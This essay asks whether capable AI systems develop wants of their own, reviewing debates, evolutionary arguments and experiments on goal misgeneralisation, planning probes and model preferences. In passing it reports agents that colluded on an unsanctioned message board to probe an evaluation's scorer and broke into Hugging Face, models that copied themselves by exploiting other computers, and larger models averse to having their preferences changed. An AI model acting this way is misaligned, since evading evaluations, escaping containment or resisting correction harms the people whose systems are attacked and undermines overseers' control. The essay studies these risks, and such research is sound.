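Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, based an objection on this gap. A system might be very good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X in any sense that matters for AI risk. One could test this by asking it the same question about Y. If it works just as hard on Y, it never wanted X and only has a good procedure for working out which actions lead to which consequences.

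Christiano pointed out that by Soares's definition language models already want things. If someone asks a model to achieve X, it will suggest ways around the obstacles, and with the right tools it will often succeed. But the user can change what the model wants by changing the prompt, he argued, while the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He accused Soares of "equivocating between definitions", because calling this behaviour "wanting" makes it sound as if the system will also undermine its safety tests.

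A commenter who agreed with Christiano pointed out that a person can think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out. One of Soares's defenders replied that this commenter had changed the subject. The defender said Soares would agree that a system can work out how to get Y without wanting Y, but was asking whether it can do so without wanting anything at all. In the defender's view, a person who thinks up such a plan to answer a question probably answers it to serve other goals. The defender thought that an AI that could answer enough hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and that answering questions probably wouldn't be the main one.

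The defender is right that these are different questions. But a system that wants only to answer the current question well would satisfy Soares's conclusion, and it need not worry anyone. Nothing about obstacles implies that the system would have some other, more important goal. That depends on the separate claim that systems tend to want something other than their training target.

A similar exchange concerned oracles, systems that only make predictions or give advice. A critic saw no reason why training would make an oracle want anything, since it can't influence its training data to suit its future goals. Someone replied that an oracle able to design a fusion power plant must anticipate obstacles and revise plans much as an agent would, so its thinking could be just as worrying. Whether a system wants something in the behaviourist sense therefore depends partly on how people connect it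 to the world. If a simple program repeatedly asks an oracle for the next step and carries it out, the combination may pursue a target very persistently even though the oracle on its own does not.

Kokotajlo, who broadly sided with Soares, thought the dispute with Christiano was mostly a misunderstanding. He said that a want users can choose and inspect would be much safer, but would still be a want. He proposed settling first whether systems that can do long-horizon tasks also want things, and then whether people will be able to see and control those wants. He agreed that users at the time could mostly choose a model's goals through the prompt and follow its written reasoning, but he doubted that this would remain true after heavy use of reinforcement learning.

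Christiano also expected more capable systems to want things more. In his view, a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of situations is likely to want reward itself, or something that consistently accompanied reward in training. He didn't think the length of the tasks mattered much.

### One task or every task?

Much of this disagreement comes from running together two statements that sound alike:

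- For every task, there is some target that the system pursues until the task is done.
- There is some target that the system pursues in every task.

Soares's argument supports only the claim that every task has a target. A taxi driver gets round every closed road on the way to one passenger's address, then does the same for the next passenger. Being good at this doesn't give the driver a lasting wish to be at any of the addresses. Drivers do have a lasting reason to drive, which is to get paid, but they didn't get it from practising navigation. A self-driving taxi might be able to navigate without having any lasting reason to drive.

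Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger statement for the scenario in the second part of their book, which follows a fictional AI called Sable. According to *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, training gave Sable tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, to probe the boundaries of every problem and never to waste a scarce resource. Sable brings these tendencies to every task, whatever anyone asked for. Yudkowsky and Soares trace such tendencies to the argument of their third chapter. Training on many hard tasks would plausibly reward general habits like these, but this is a claim about what training rewards, as Christiano's is, and the need to overcome obstacles within a task doesn't establish it.

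A target that lasts for only one task can still be unsafe. A system might resist being switched off until it has finished, and the longer the task, the less reassuring it is that the target will eventually lapse. A system told to run a company for ten years would keep the same target through thousands of smaller tasks. But its owners would have chosen that target, and they could give its successor a different one.

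Human wants don't show which pattern to expect. One commenter said that many of her own wants come and go without any effort to preserve them, much as a business might sell apple pies while they are profitable and close when they aren't. Another replied that the owner of the business wanted money or status all along, and that these wants persist. The first commenter suspected that the more flexible kind of want might be more basic and more likely to appear in AI, but she knew of no simple mathematics for it.

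### What a proof of necessity can show

A proof that performing well at long tasks requires a system to have a certain internal structure would help Soares's case. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal ψ is an instruction such as "reach state s eventually", a sequence of such steps, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

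The agent is a rule that takes in the history so far and a goal ψ, and returns an action. It counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that anyone who can query such an agent can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The deeper the goals an agent can achieve, the more accurate the world model its behaviour contains. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and about 0.024 for goals of depth 1,001.

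The method is to make the agent choose between two goals that can't both be met. Suppose a door opens on some fraction of pushes, and a robot must press one of two buttons before a run of 100 pushes. The left button is correct if the door opens at most 30 times, and the right button is correct if it opens more often. A competent robot will press the button more likely to be correct. If someone repeats the test with limits of 31, 32 and so on, the limit at which the robot switches buttons shows roughly how often the door opens.

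Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover a useful model of the world from the choices of an agent that needs to look only one step ahead, even if the agent is perfect. So Soares was right that long horizons require a system to have something that short ones do not. But the theorem shows that the system needs knowledge of how the world works, while the goal ψ is an input that somebody else supplies.

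The theorem fits Christiano's picture fairly well. An agent that ignored its instructions and always pursued one favourite outcome would fail at any goal that excluded that outcome, so it wouldn't count as competent. But the theorem still allows an agent to have a favourite outcome that it pursues whenever doing so only slightly reduces its success, and a larger δ allows a greater reduction.

Later work has changed the assumptions but reached the same kind of conclusion. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that can't see the whole state. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent can be uniformly competent at every goal, and that theorems should deal with particular goals. Richens and colleagues' proof, however, needs competence at only n suitably chosen goals. *What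 Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives a predictive internal state from good average performance on prediction tasks. These results all concern what a capable agent must know. A proof that it must have wants of its own would have to show that it pursues some target that isn't in its instructions.

### What would count against the argument?

Christiano asked for an example of a task that AI would be unable to do until it wanted things. He suspected Soares would still be writing the same post after AI had made research and development ten times faster. A commenter answered with a test Soares had suggested elsewhere. Developers could train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it came up with the indirect proposals that later thinkers reached, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. Another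 commenter predicted that an AI wouldn't reliably trade on its own behalf before it wanted things, but this is hardly a test because trading on one's own behalf already involves wanting what one trades for.

The same commenter thought that when models do impressive things without wanting anything, this mostly shows that those things were easier than they looked. That may be true, but if every task is judged easy once a model has done it without wanting anything, no result can count against the argument. Its defenders need to say beforehand which tasks are hard enough to require wanting things.

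The AI safety researcher Alex Turner gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be human raters who didn't know which was which, or language models that agreed with human raters at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If AI did write such novels, he was 85% confident that AI as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could do it. Together these estimates imply a chance of about 60% that a tool-like AI would write such novels by that date. He expected most of the apparent agency to come from programs that prompted the model to plan, criticise and revise.

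It's unclear whether AI met this standard in time. Traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 75% chance that AI would be able to write even a passable novel before 2028, according to an undated list of related questions beside *Will an AI agent write a New York Times bestselling book*. Such a forecast is weak evidence and no substitute for the blinded comparison that Turner described.

The part about tools is harder to judge, because Turner and his critics never agreed on what "tool-like" means. One critic thought defining it would take new scientific insights. Turner replied that people could simply poll AI researchers on how much a system seemed to want things. Another commenter proposed that a system is tool-like if it has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its instructions. By that definition, testers could give a model many tasks with conflicting targets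 and check whether it kept bringing about an outcome nobody asked for.

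## Do selection and market pressure give AI systems drives of their own?

Natural selection gave animals drives such as self-preservation because those that never ate, fled or mated left no descendants. Some researchers expect selection to act on AI systems in the same way. If so, AI systems would develop drives even if long tasks didn't require them.

### From survival to self-interest

The most general version of the argument relies on almost no facts about AI. In *There is only one goal or drive*, Jamie Freestone argues that anything that fails to keep itself going tends to disappear, so what remains will mostly be what was good at lasting. He applies this to an AI that manages somebody's schedule. Freestone thinks that because a system has to last before it can do anything else, in the long run an AI will manage schedules only if doing so helps it to last. This reverses the familiar worry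 that the AI will protect itself in order to go on managing the schedule.

He admits that the principle is a tautology, and it proves less than he wants. Things that last must have some property that made them last, but that property need not be an effort to survive. Hammers, for example, have lasted for thousands of years because people find them useful and keep making more.

Freestone also qualifies his argument heavily. He thinks people are safe from rogue AI as long as an AI's tasks are unconnected to its own survival and reproduction, and he doubts that current systems have goals at all. He imagines a powerful AI that destroys humanity and then shuts down because it never had a drive to keep the power stations running. One of his readers suggested that an AI would last mainly by satisfying its developers, so it might pursue their satisfaction rather than its own upgrades, much as many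 people want sex without wanting children.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection could shape AI systems. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how many copies the variants leave. AI development arguably has all three, since models differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and the successful ones spread. He argued that competition would weaken safety measures and that selection would then favour selfish systems. He expected these systems to acquire the drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources that evolved creatures have.

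The last step is the weak one. Competition between firms selects for whatever helps a firm win. A model that cuts corners for its owner may spread quickly, but if a model put its own survival before its owner's interests, the owner would normally treat that as a fault.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels make a more conditional claim. They ask what would happen if AI systems could themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, which they think may soon be possible. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems reproduce in an open environment where nobody sets the criteria.

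Even the philosopher Maarten Boudry, a critic of their paper, accepts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that an ecosystem can produce selfishness in software. One example is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Digital evolution of this kind has produced parasites, some of which live off other parasites. Such replicators can cause harm without being clever. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

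But replication doesn't guarantee that survival skills will evolve. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built tiny language models that reproduce. Each model writes a string of text, its genome. Running this string as a program trains a new model to write the same string, and any errors in the writing are mutations. Hintze gave 100 of these models a fixed computing budget in each generation, so those that copied themselves accurately and with less computation left more working offspring. Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%.

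In an earlier run, Hintze chose the parents by how few resources they used to replicate, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that had barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in generation 18. Selection had favoured whatever met Hintze's criterion, even though this led to extinction.

### What machine learning selects

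Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, accepts that selection shapes AI, but he argues that it acts on different things from those it acts on in nature:

1. What a process selects determines what survives, and therefore what exists.
2. Evolution selects whole organisms. DNA has to pass from one living thing to the next without a break, so every ability that animals have evolved in creatures that managed to stay alive and reproduce.
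3. Machine learning selects parameters that reduce the loss on training tasks. Developers also select the architectures, training procedures and datasets that produce useful systems.
4. None of these criteria rewards a system for its own persistence.
5. So training does not give systems survival drives by default. It gives them "responsive agency", meaning that they apply intelligence to a task when somebody prompts them or gives them a role.

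Drexler adds that biological evolution and AI development differ in how failure and inheritance work. A dead animal contributes nothing further, but a training program can use even a poor intermediate version of a model to determine which way to adjust the parameters. Research groups can adopt each other's innovations at once, whereas bats could not acquire wings from birds. Copies of a deployed model can also share updates based on their combined experience, so preserving knowledge does not require preserving any individual copy.

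Hintze's work gives this some support. He selected one lineage of his models for skill at a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. It reached a perfect score in 107 steps. Along the way, one mutation doubled the computation needed to make a copy, and another damaged the part of the genome that generated useful variation. Neither affected the score enough for selection to remove it. The result illustrates Drexler's principle, but it doesn't show what happens in a large commercial model, because these models were tiny and Hintze still required each parent to have at least one working child.

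Drexler's fifth step doesn't follow strictly from his fourth. Training can strengthen behaviour that nobody rewarded directly if that behaviour raises the score. Suppose a model practises week-long projects in an environment where a fault sometimes stops it early, leaving it with no reward. If the model can prevent the fault or work around it, training will favour avoiding interruption, although the developers never meant to reward persistence. The result might be a general drive, or only a habit that appears in similar projects.

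Drexler concedes much of this in a footnote. He lists several sources of goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour: reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of the human behaviour in training texts, architectures that maintain a goal over time, and economic pressure on AI and on companies. He calls the result contingent agency, and he thinks developers and governments can do something about its sources. He also argues that rewards in reinforcement learning are signals for adjusting parameters, so a system that learns to win a game doesn't thereby learn to want to play it.

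The concession about imitation is significant because language models learn from the writing of people who value their lives, seek power and make long-term plans. Drexler thinks learned patterns depend on context and are therefore easier to change than evolved drives. He offers no measurements to support this, and the origin of a motive doesn't determine how persistent it is. A model that learned self-preservation from novels and showed it in every context would still have a drive.

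### Breeding or going feral?

Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, and Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich independently made the same comparison in reply to Hendrycks. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they grant that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. Breeders could make dogs docile because they controlled which ones reproduced. AI companies, customers and regulators likewise favour systems that are obedient and helpful, sometimes to the point of flattery. On this view, AI would evolve selfish drives only if it went feral, meaning it reproduced without human supervision.

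Müller and his co-authors find the comparison with livestock breeding too comforting. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but selecting AI systems for intelligence may reduce the advantage that lets people stay in control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become no harder to control despite decades of selection for strength. Chess programs are a poor test, because they only choose among legal moves, whereas an agent that writes code and runs commands on a network has many more options.

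A second objection is that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and some users will select for engagement, evading filters or use in attacks. Boudry replies that this is still breeding. Medieval dog breeds also came from thousands of owners with different tastes, and if bad people breed bad traits into AI, the traits serve those people's purposes. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI is already evolving blindly. It is less helpful to people who have to deal with these models, because a model bred to evade filters will do so regardless of whose purpose it serves.

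Müller, Steels and Szathmáry continued the exchange in *Reply to Boudry*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. They argued that even breeding can go wrong because the evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, as opposed to its genes. They mean that developers will have to judge systems by their outward behaviour, which makes it hard to test for rare catastrophic failures.

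Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), agreed that this is probably true and carries some risk. But he pointed out that breeders domesticated dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics, which shows that people can breed for docility without understanding the mechanism. The example doesn't address rare failures, which are a much smaller problem in a dog than in an AI system that handles millions of tasks a day. If such a system fails catastrophically in one task out of a million, a thousand tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but it will probably occur on the first day of use.

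Breeders can also select for the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study a population whose members each choose between two actions, taking the first with probability f. In each generation, the first action succeeds with probability p and the second succeeds otherwise. Those who chose the action that failed leave no offspring. The population grows fastest in the long run when f equals p, because a population that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time it failed. Any other value of f lowers the expected logarithm of growth per generation by

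p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

If p is 0.7 but a faulty evaluator pushes f to 0.5, the loss is about 0.08, so the population typically grows about 8% less per generation than it could. Lo and Zhao prove that generating and testing more variants of themselves only makes agents reach the evaluator's mistaken target sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection by real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. A faulty test can therefore give systems the wrong target without giving them any interest in their own survival.

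Müller and his co-authors also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They grant that evolution did not produce this ability, but think the ability could let uncontrolled evolution begin. Copying alone is not enough for that because, as Hintze explains, a model that copies its parameter file exactly creates no variation for selection to work on.

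The variation could come from parts of the system other than the model's parameters. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that evaluators check five things: whether the system can create new instances, whether prompts, memories or tools persist from one instance to the next, whether these can change, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether the system has access to things like browsers and cloud computers. By this standard, two copies of a model with identical parameters but different saved notes could count as variants.

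Boudry would also ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, and he thinks it plausible that some will eventually go feral, through accident or malice. He and Müller's group mainly disagree about how close current systems are to that point. Neither argument implies that a system must acquire survival drives merely by becoming more capable.

### What buyers pay for

The economic argument for goal-directed AI does not depend on AI systems replicating or evolving. People buy AI to get things done, and a system that reaches an outcome by itself saves them more work than one that needs instructions at every step.

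Shah considered this argument in *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* (2019), soon after he had rejected the coherence argument. People have goals and build AI to help achieve them, so they will want the human and the AI together to be goal-directed. If the AI is much more capable than the person, the person may do best to hand over most decisions. Goal-directed systems can also find solutions that people would not have thought of, as AlphaGo did with Go moves that surprised experts. But Shah thought that the AI itself need not have long-term goals. A person could decide each day what it should do, and it would plan only for that day, though he did not claim that this would be safe.

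A reader who debated Boudry online claimed that intelligence, at least as people create it artificially, necessarily brings goal-seeking with it. Boudry answered that intelligence doesn't automatically include a ranking of outcomes. Somebody has to program that ranking or breed it in through selection.

The reader responded that wanting is almost inevitable for complex tasks, though a chess engine can play very well without wanting to win. On this view, the best possible machine for increasing a country's economic output would have to want output to grow, because rules of thumb such as keeping interest rates low would miss unusual measures that work better. Like Soares, the reader expected such a machine to end up wanting something other than its training target. The two sides are closer than they seem, because the reader meant intelligence produced by reinforcement learning, which is itself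 a kind of selection. They disagree about what that selection instils, and resolving this requires evidence from trained models.

Grace argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that systems that push towards certain outcomes without having consistent preferences may often serve businesses better than perfect utility maximisers. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied in the same year that people will want AI to achieve difficult outcomes in the real world, which gives developers a reason to build systems that pursue goals. Both points can be true, since most products might need only weak goal-directedness while a few very valuable ones need much more.

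Even a strong incentive makes goal-directed systems likely but not inevitable. The incentive depends on how much better such systems perform, how much damage they do when they go wrong, and who pays for that damage. If customers were liable for everything their agents did, more of them would buy systems that stop and ask. Drexler describes one way to organise such work, in which some models draft plans, others criticise them, and people choose between them. Further models carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, while monitoring systems report on the results.

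He accepts that this arrangement does not address some kinds of failure. It also takes time, since somebody has to read the plans, and a competitor who skips that step may get to market first. Each firm still has a choice, but restraint puts it at a greater disadvantage if its rivals choose speed.

Buyers also have little reason to pay for an AI system with drives of its own. A customer wants an agent that finishes the customer's project, and an agent that wanted to keep running afterwards would only add to the customer's costs. Economic pressure therefore favours systems that strongly pursue the goals they are assigned. It would produce lasting drives mainly as a side effect of how developers train systems to do this.

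### One agent or many parts?

Most arguments about drives assume a single agent that has them. Plan A is an optimistic scenario for the future of AI by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. According to Boudry, Séb Krier, who works at Google, complained that the scenario assumed AI capabilities "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own". The AI Futures Project answered that people inside the leading AI companies routinely talk about models' motivations because it helps them predict what the models will do. It added that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals.

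Boudry thinks the group misunderstood Krier, and he is right about the second part of its answer. Krier objected that each AI in Plan A had a set of drives coherent enough to make it one agent, not that Plan A had only one AI. A world with a thousand AIs could contain a thousand such agents or none. The first part of the answer is better, since it would be odd to reject a way of talking that predicts behaviour well. But predicting what a model will do within one project doesn't require it to have motives that last across all its projects.

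The assumption of a single agent is harder to defend for what Drexler calls "compound AI systems", in which one product may call on dozens of models that each do a brief job and then stop. Similarly, he sees AI that helps develop better AI as a development process that creates, modifies and discards models, rather than as a lasting entity that modifies itself.

The whole system could still have a goal. A company can pursue the same market for fifty years while its entire staff changes. In an AI system, the target could be in a prompt, a task list or a memory file that each new model reads before it starts work. The system would then return to its target after every setback, which is all that Soares means by wanting, even if no model in it ran for more than a minute.

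In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

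One of Boudry's readers saw functional self-preservation and replication in the incident. But in METR's account, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which suggests a narrower motive. That goal came from the test they had been given, and they didn't need a survival drive to pursue it together or to break into an outside company while doing so.

Splitting a system into short-lived models therefore weakens the case for animal-like drives more than the case for persistent goals. It also changes where developers would have to look for a goal. They can read and edit a goal that is written in a file, but if the goal emerges from the messages the models send each other, they could test every model separately and still miss it.

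## Do trained models acquire goals, and do these grow steadier with capability?

Researchers have to examine trained models to learn how often training produces goals that nobody intended. They can't work this out just from knowing which behavior gets rewarded. They have examined both small game-playing agents and commercial language models. Their experiments measure different things, including persistence, internal plans, effort and consistent preferences, so evidence that a model has a goal in one sense may be only weak evidence that it has one in another.

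### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

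Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than its training target. This differs from an ordinary failure, in which the agent gets stuck or runs into a monster.

During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. Shah and his co-authors repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of the level went for it wherever it was. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin through further training on levels with the coin elsewhere, even though it received no reward information there.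 The wrong goal was therefore avoidable, but the 2% remedy works only if developers know which distinction the training levels have left out.

The original agents' exact goal is harder to identify. They could have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it. But the agent also had a "critic", a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses actions. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates, so the two components had learned different substitutes for the coin.

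These agents wanted to go right in the behaviourist sense, since they did so on unfamiliar levels and despite many obstacles. This is a minimal kind of wanting, because "right" is a direction, not an outcome the agent could achieve.

Another game gives a clearer case of wanting an outcome. An agent earned a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When Langosco and colleagues provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

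This is the kind of result we would expect from Soares's "tangled web of correlates". But the experimenters designed the training levels so that the wrong target worked as well as the right one, or nearly so. They argue that such substitutes are common in complex environments, which is plausible, but we can't tell from their games how common they are.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

None of these results required looking inside an agent for a represented goal. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for something close to one in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent learned only from 250 million moves and the rewards that followed, without being given a planning program or an explicit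 model of the game.

Bush and colleagues suspected that, for each square, the agent stored the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. To check, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

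A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the agent's plans to see whether its behaviour would change. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent would normally take the short one. They altered its internal activity to represent the short route as squares it would never enter and its next move as a step towards the long route. The agent then took the long route and still solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. Random alterations of similar size achieved this in only about 30%. Steering a box along a longer route worked less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts.

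This is strong evidence that training can produce internal plans that nobody built in. The agent had internal states that represented future events and helped bring them about. But those events were steps toward a solution. The researchers counted an intervention as successful only if the agent still solved the puzzle, so the successful interventions changed how the agent reached the solution, not what it was trying to achieve.

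The agent was also unusually easy to interpret, because its internal layout corresponded to the squares of the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### A language model with a rough map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model was shown a grid with walls, written as text, and told to reach a goal square one step at a time. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on 7 × 7 grids to 79% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than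 to quirks of the layout.

It also handled intermediate goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. On grids with two equally short routes, one containing a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from games in its training data. If so, this is a small example of a model being drawn to something nobody asked it to pursue. But the attraction was weak. On the grids with two routes, the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

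Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. Even on the largest grids, the estimated positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones. About 58% of the model's mistakes would have been sensible moves if this rough map had been accurate. The model may therefore have been trying to reach the goal while being wrong about where things were. But overall, the true grid predicted its moves better than the rough map did. The rough map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, though this also gives any move more chances to count as correct.

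The model's plans were much harder to read than the Sokoban agent's. After the model had finished its written reasoning, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

The researchers had less success changing the model's behaviour from the inside. Altering a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the model answered. So they could read something like a represented goal, but they did not show that this representation guided the model.

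### How hard do models try?

It would be unfair to say that a model lacks a goal because it fails at something it can't do. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by taking ability into account. They define goal-directedness as

(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score it would get by making full use of its abilities.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, and a model would average 17 if it measured the blocks as carefully as it could. If it averages 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. Because the score is relative to the model's own ability, a clumsy model can score 1 by doing its best, while a brilliant one scores 0 if it does no better than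 random choice.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025 on tasks with three to five simulated blocks. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each reading contained a random error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more.

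Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement they fell well short of what their abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across different tasks, including one where a tower kept collapsing and the model had to decide whether to rebuild it. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

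More able models did not consistently make more effort. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Both were new at the time, so the results don't rule out a trend, but eight models from three companies are too few to establish one.

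These scores cover only assigned tasks. A model that cuts its measurements short might be careless, or its training might have taught it to keep answers brief. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such background aims could compete with the task. A low score could therefore mean that a model has only a weak goal or that it has a different one.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

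Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models what they would prefer instead of giving them tasks. For *Utility Engineering*, they wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from the gift of a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 language models, which had to answer only "A" or "B", and repeated the questions with the order reversed.

They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. Because models sometimes change their answers, each outcome x had both an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of preferring x to y is

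P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the standard normal curve's cumulative probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models' answers fitted a utility function better. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle like the one behind the money pump in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Their preferences between gambles also came closer to matching expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

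Mazeika and colleagues fixed the list of outcomes in advance and tested the fitted utility function on the models' choices, so it could have failed. Their result therefore can't be explained by Shah's point that a utility function can be invented for any behaviour. They conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and some of the apparent values are disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, though the researchers say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes. But larger models also tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion.

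The basic finding holds for newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-back choices across seven models and four subjects (religions, animals, countries and policies). The small Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.6%, about the same as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. By this measure, at least, models no longer need to be very large to have consistent preferences.

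The meaning of this consistency is less clear, partly because the format of the questions can distort the results. If a model always answers "A", whatever the options are, and researchers reverse the order and average the results, each outcome wins half the time. The model then looks indifferent between the outcomes when it is only responding to a letter. This bias occurs in practice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found almost no preference cycles in choices between investment portfolios, but Gemma 4 scored zero on a test of whether a model treats identical portfolios alike. The models' choices between two options could also depend on what other options were available.

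Forced choices also can't reveal the preferential gaps that Thornley described. A model with no preference between the egg and the wedding album still has to pick a letter. If it picks each half the time, it looks exactly like a model that values them equally.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise a wider concern about using surveys to find a model's values. They asked whether survey results on cultural values reflect the model or the design of the test, and whether a model's answers on a few issues predict its answers on others. They found significant limitations in current methods. This is a reason to check that the same values appear under very different wordings before attributing them to the model, though it doesn't refute *Utility Engineering*, which used many more comparisons and varied their order.

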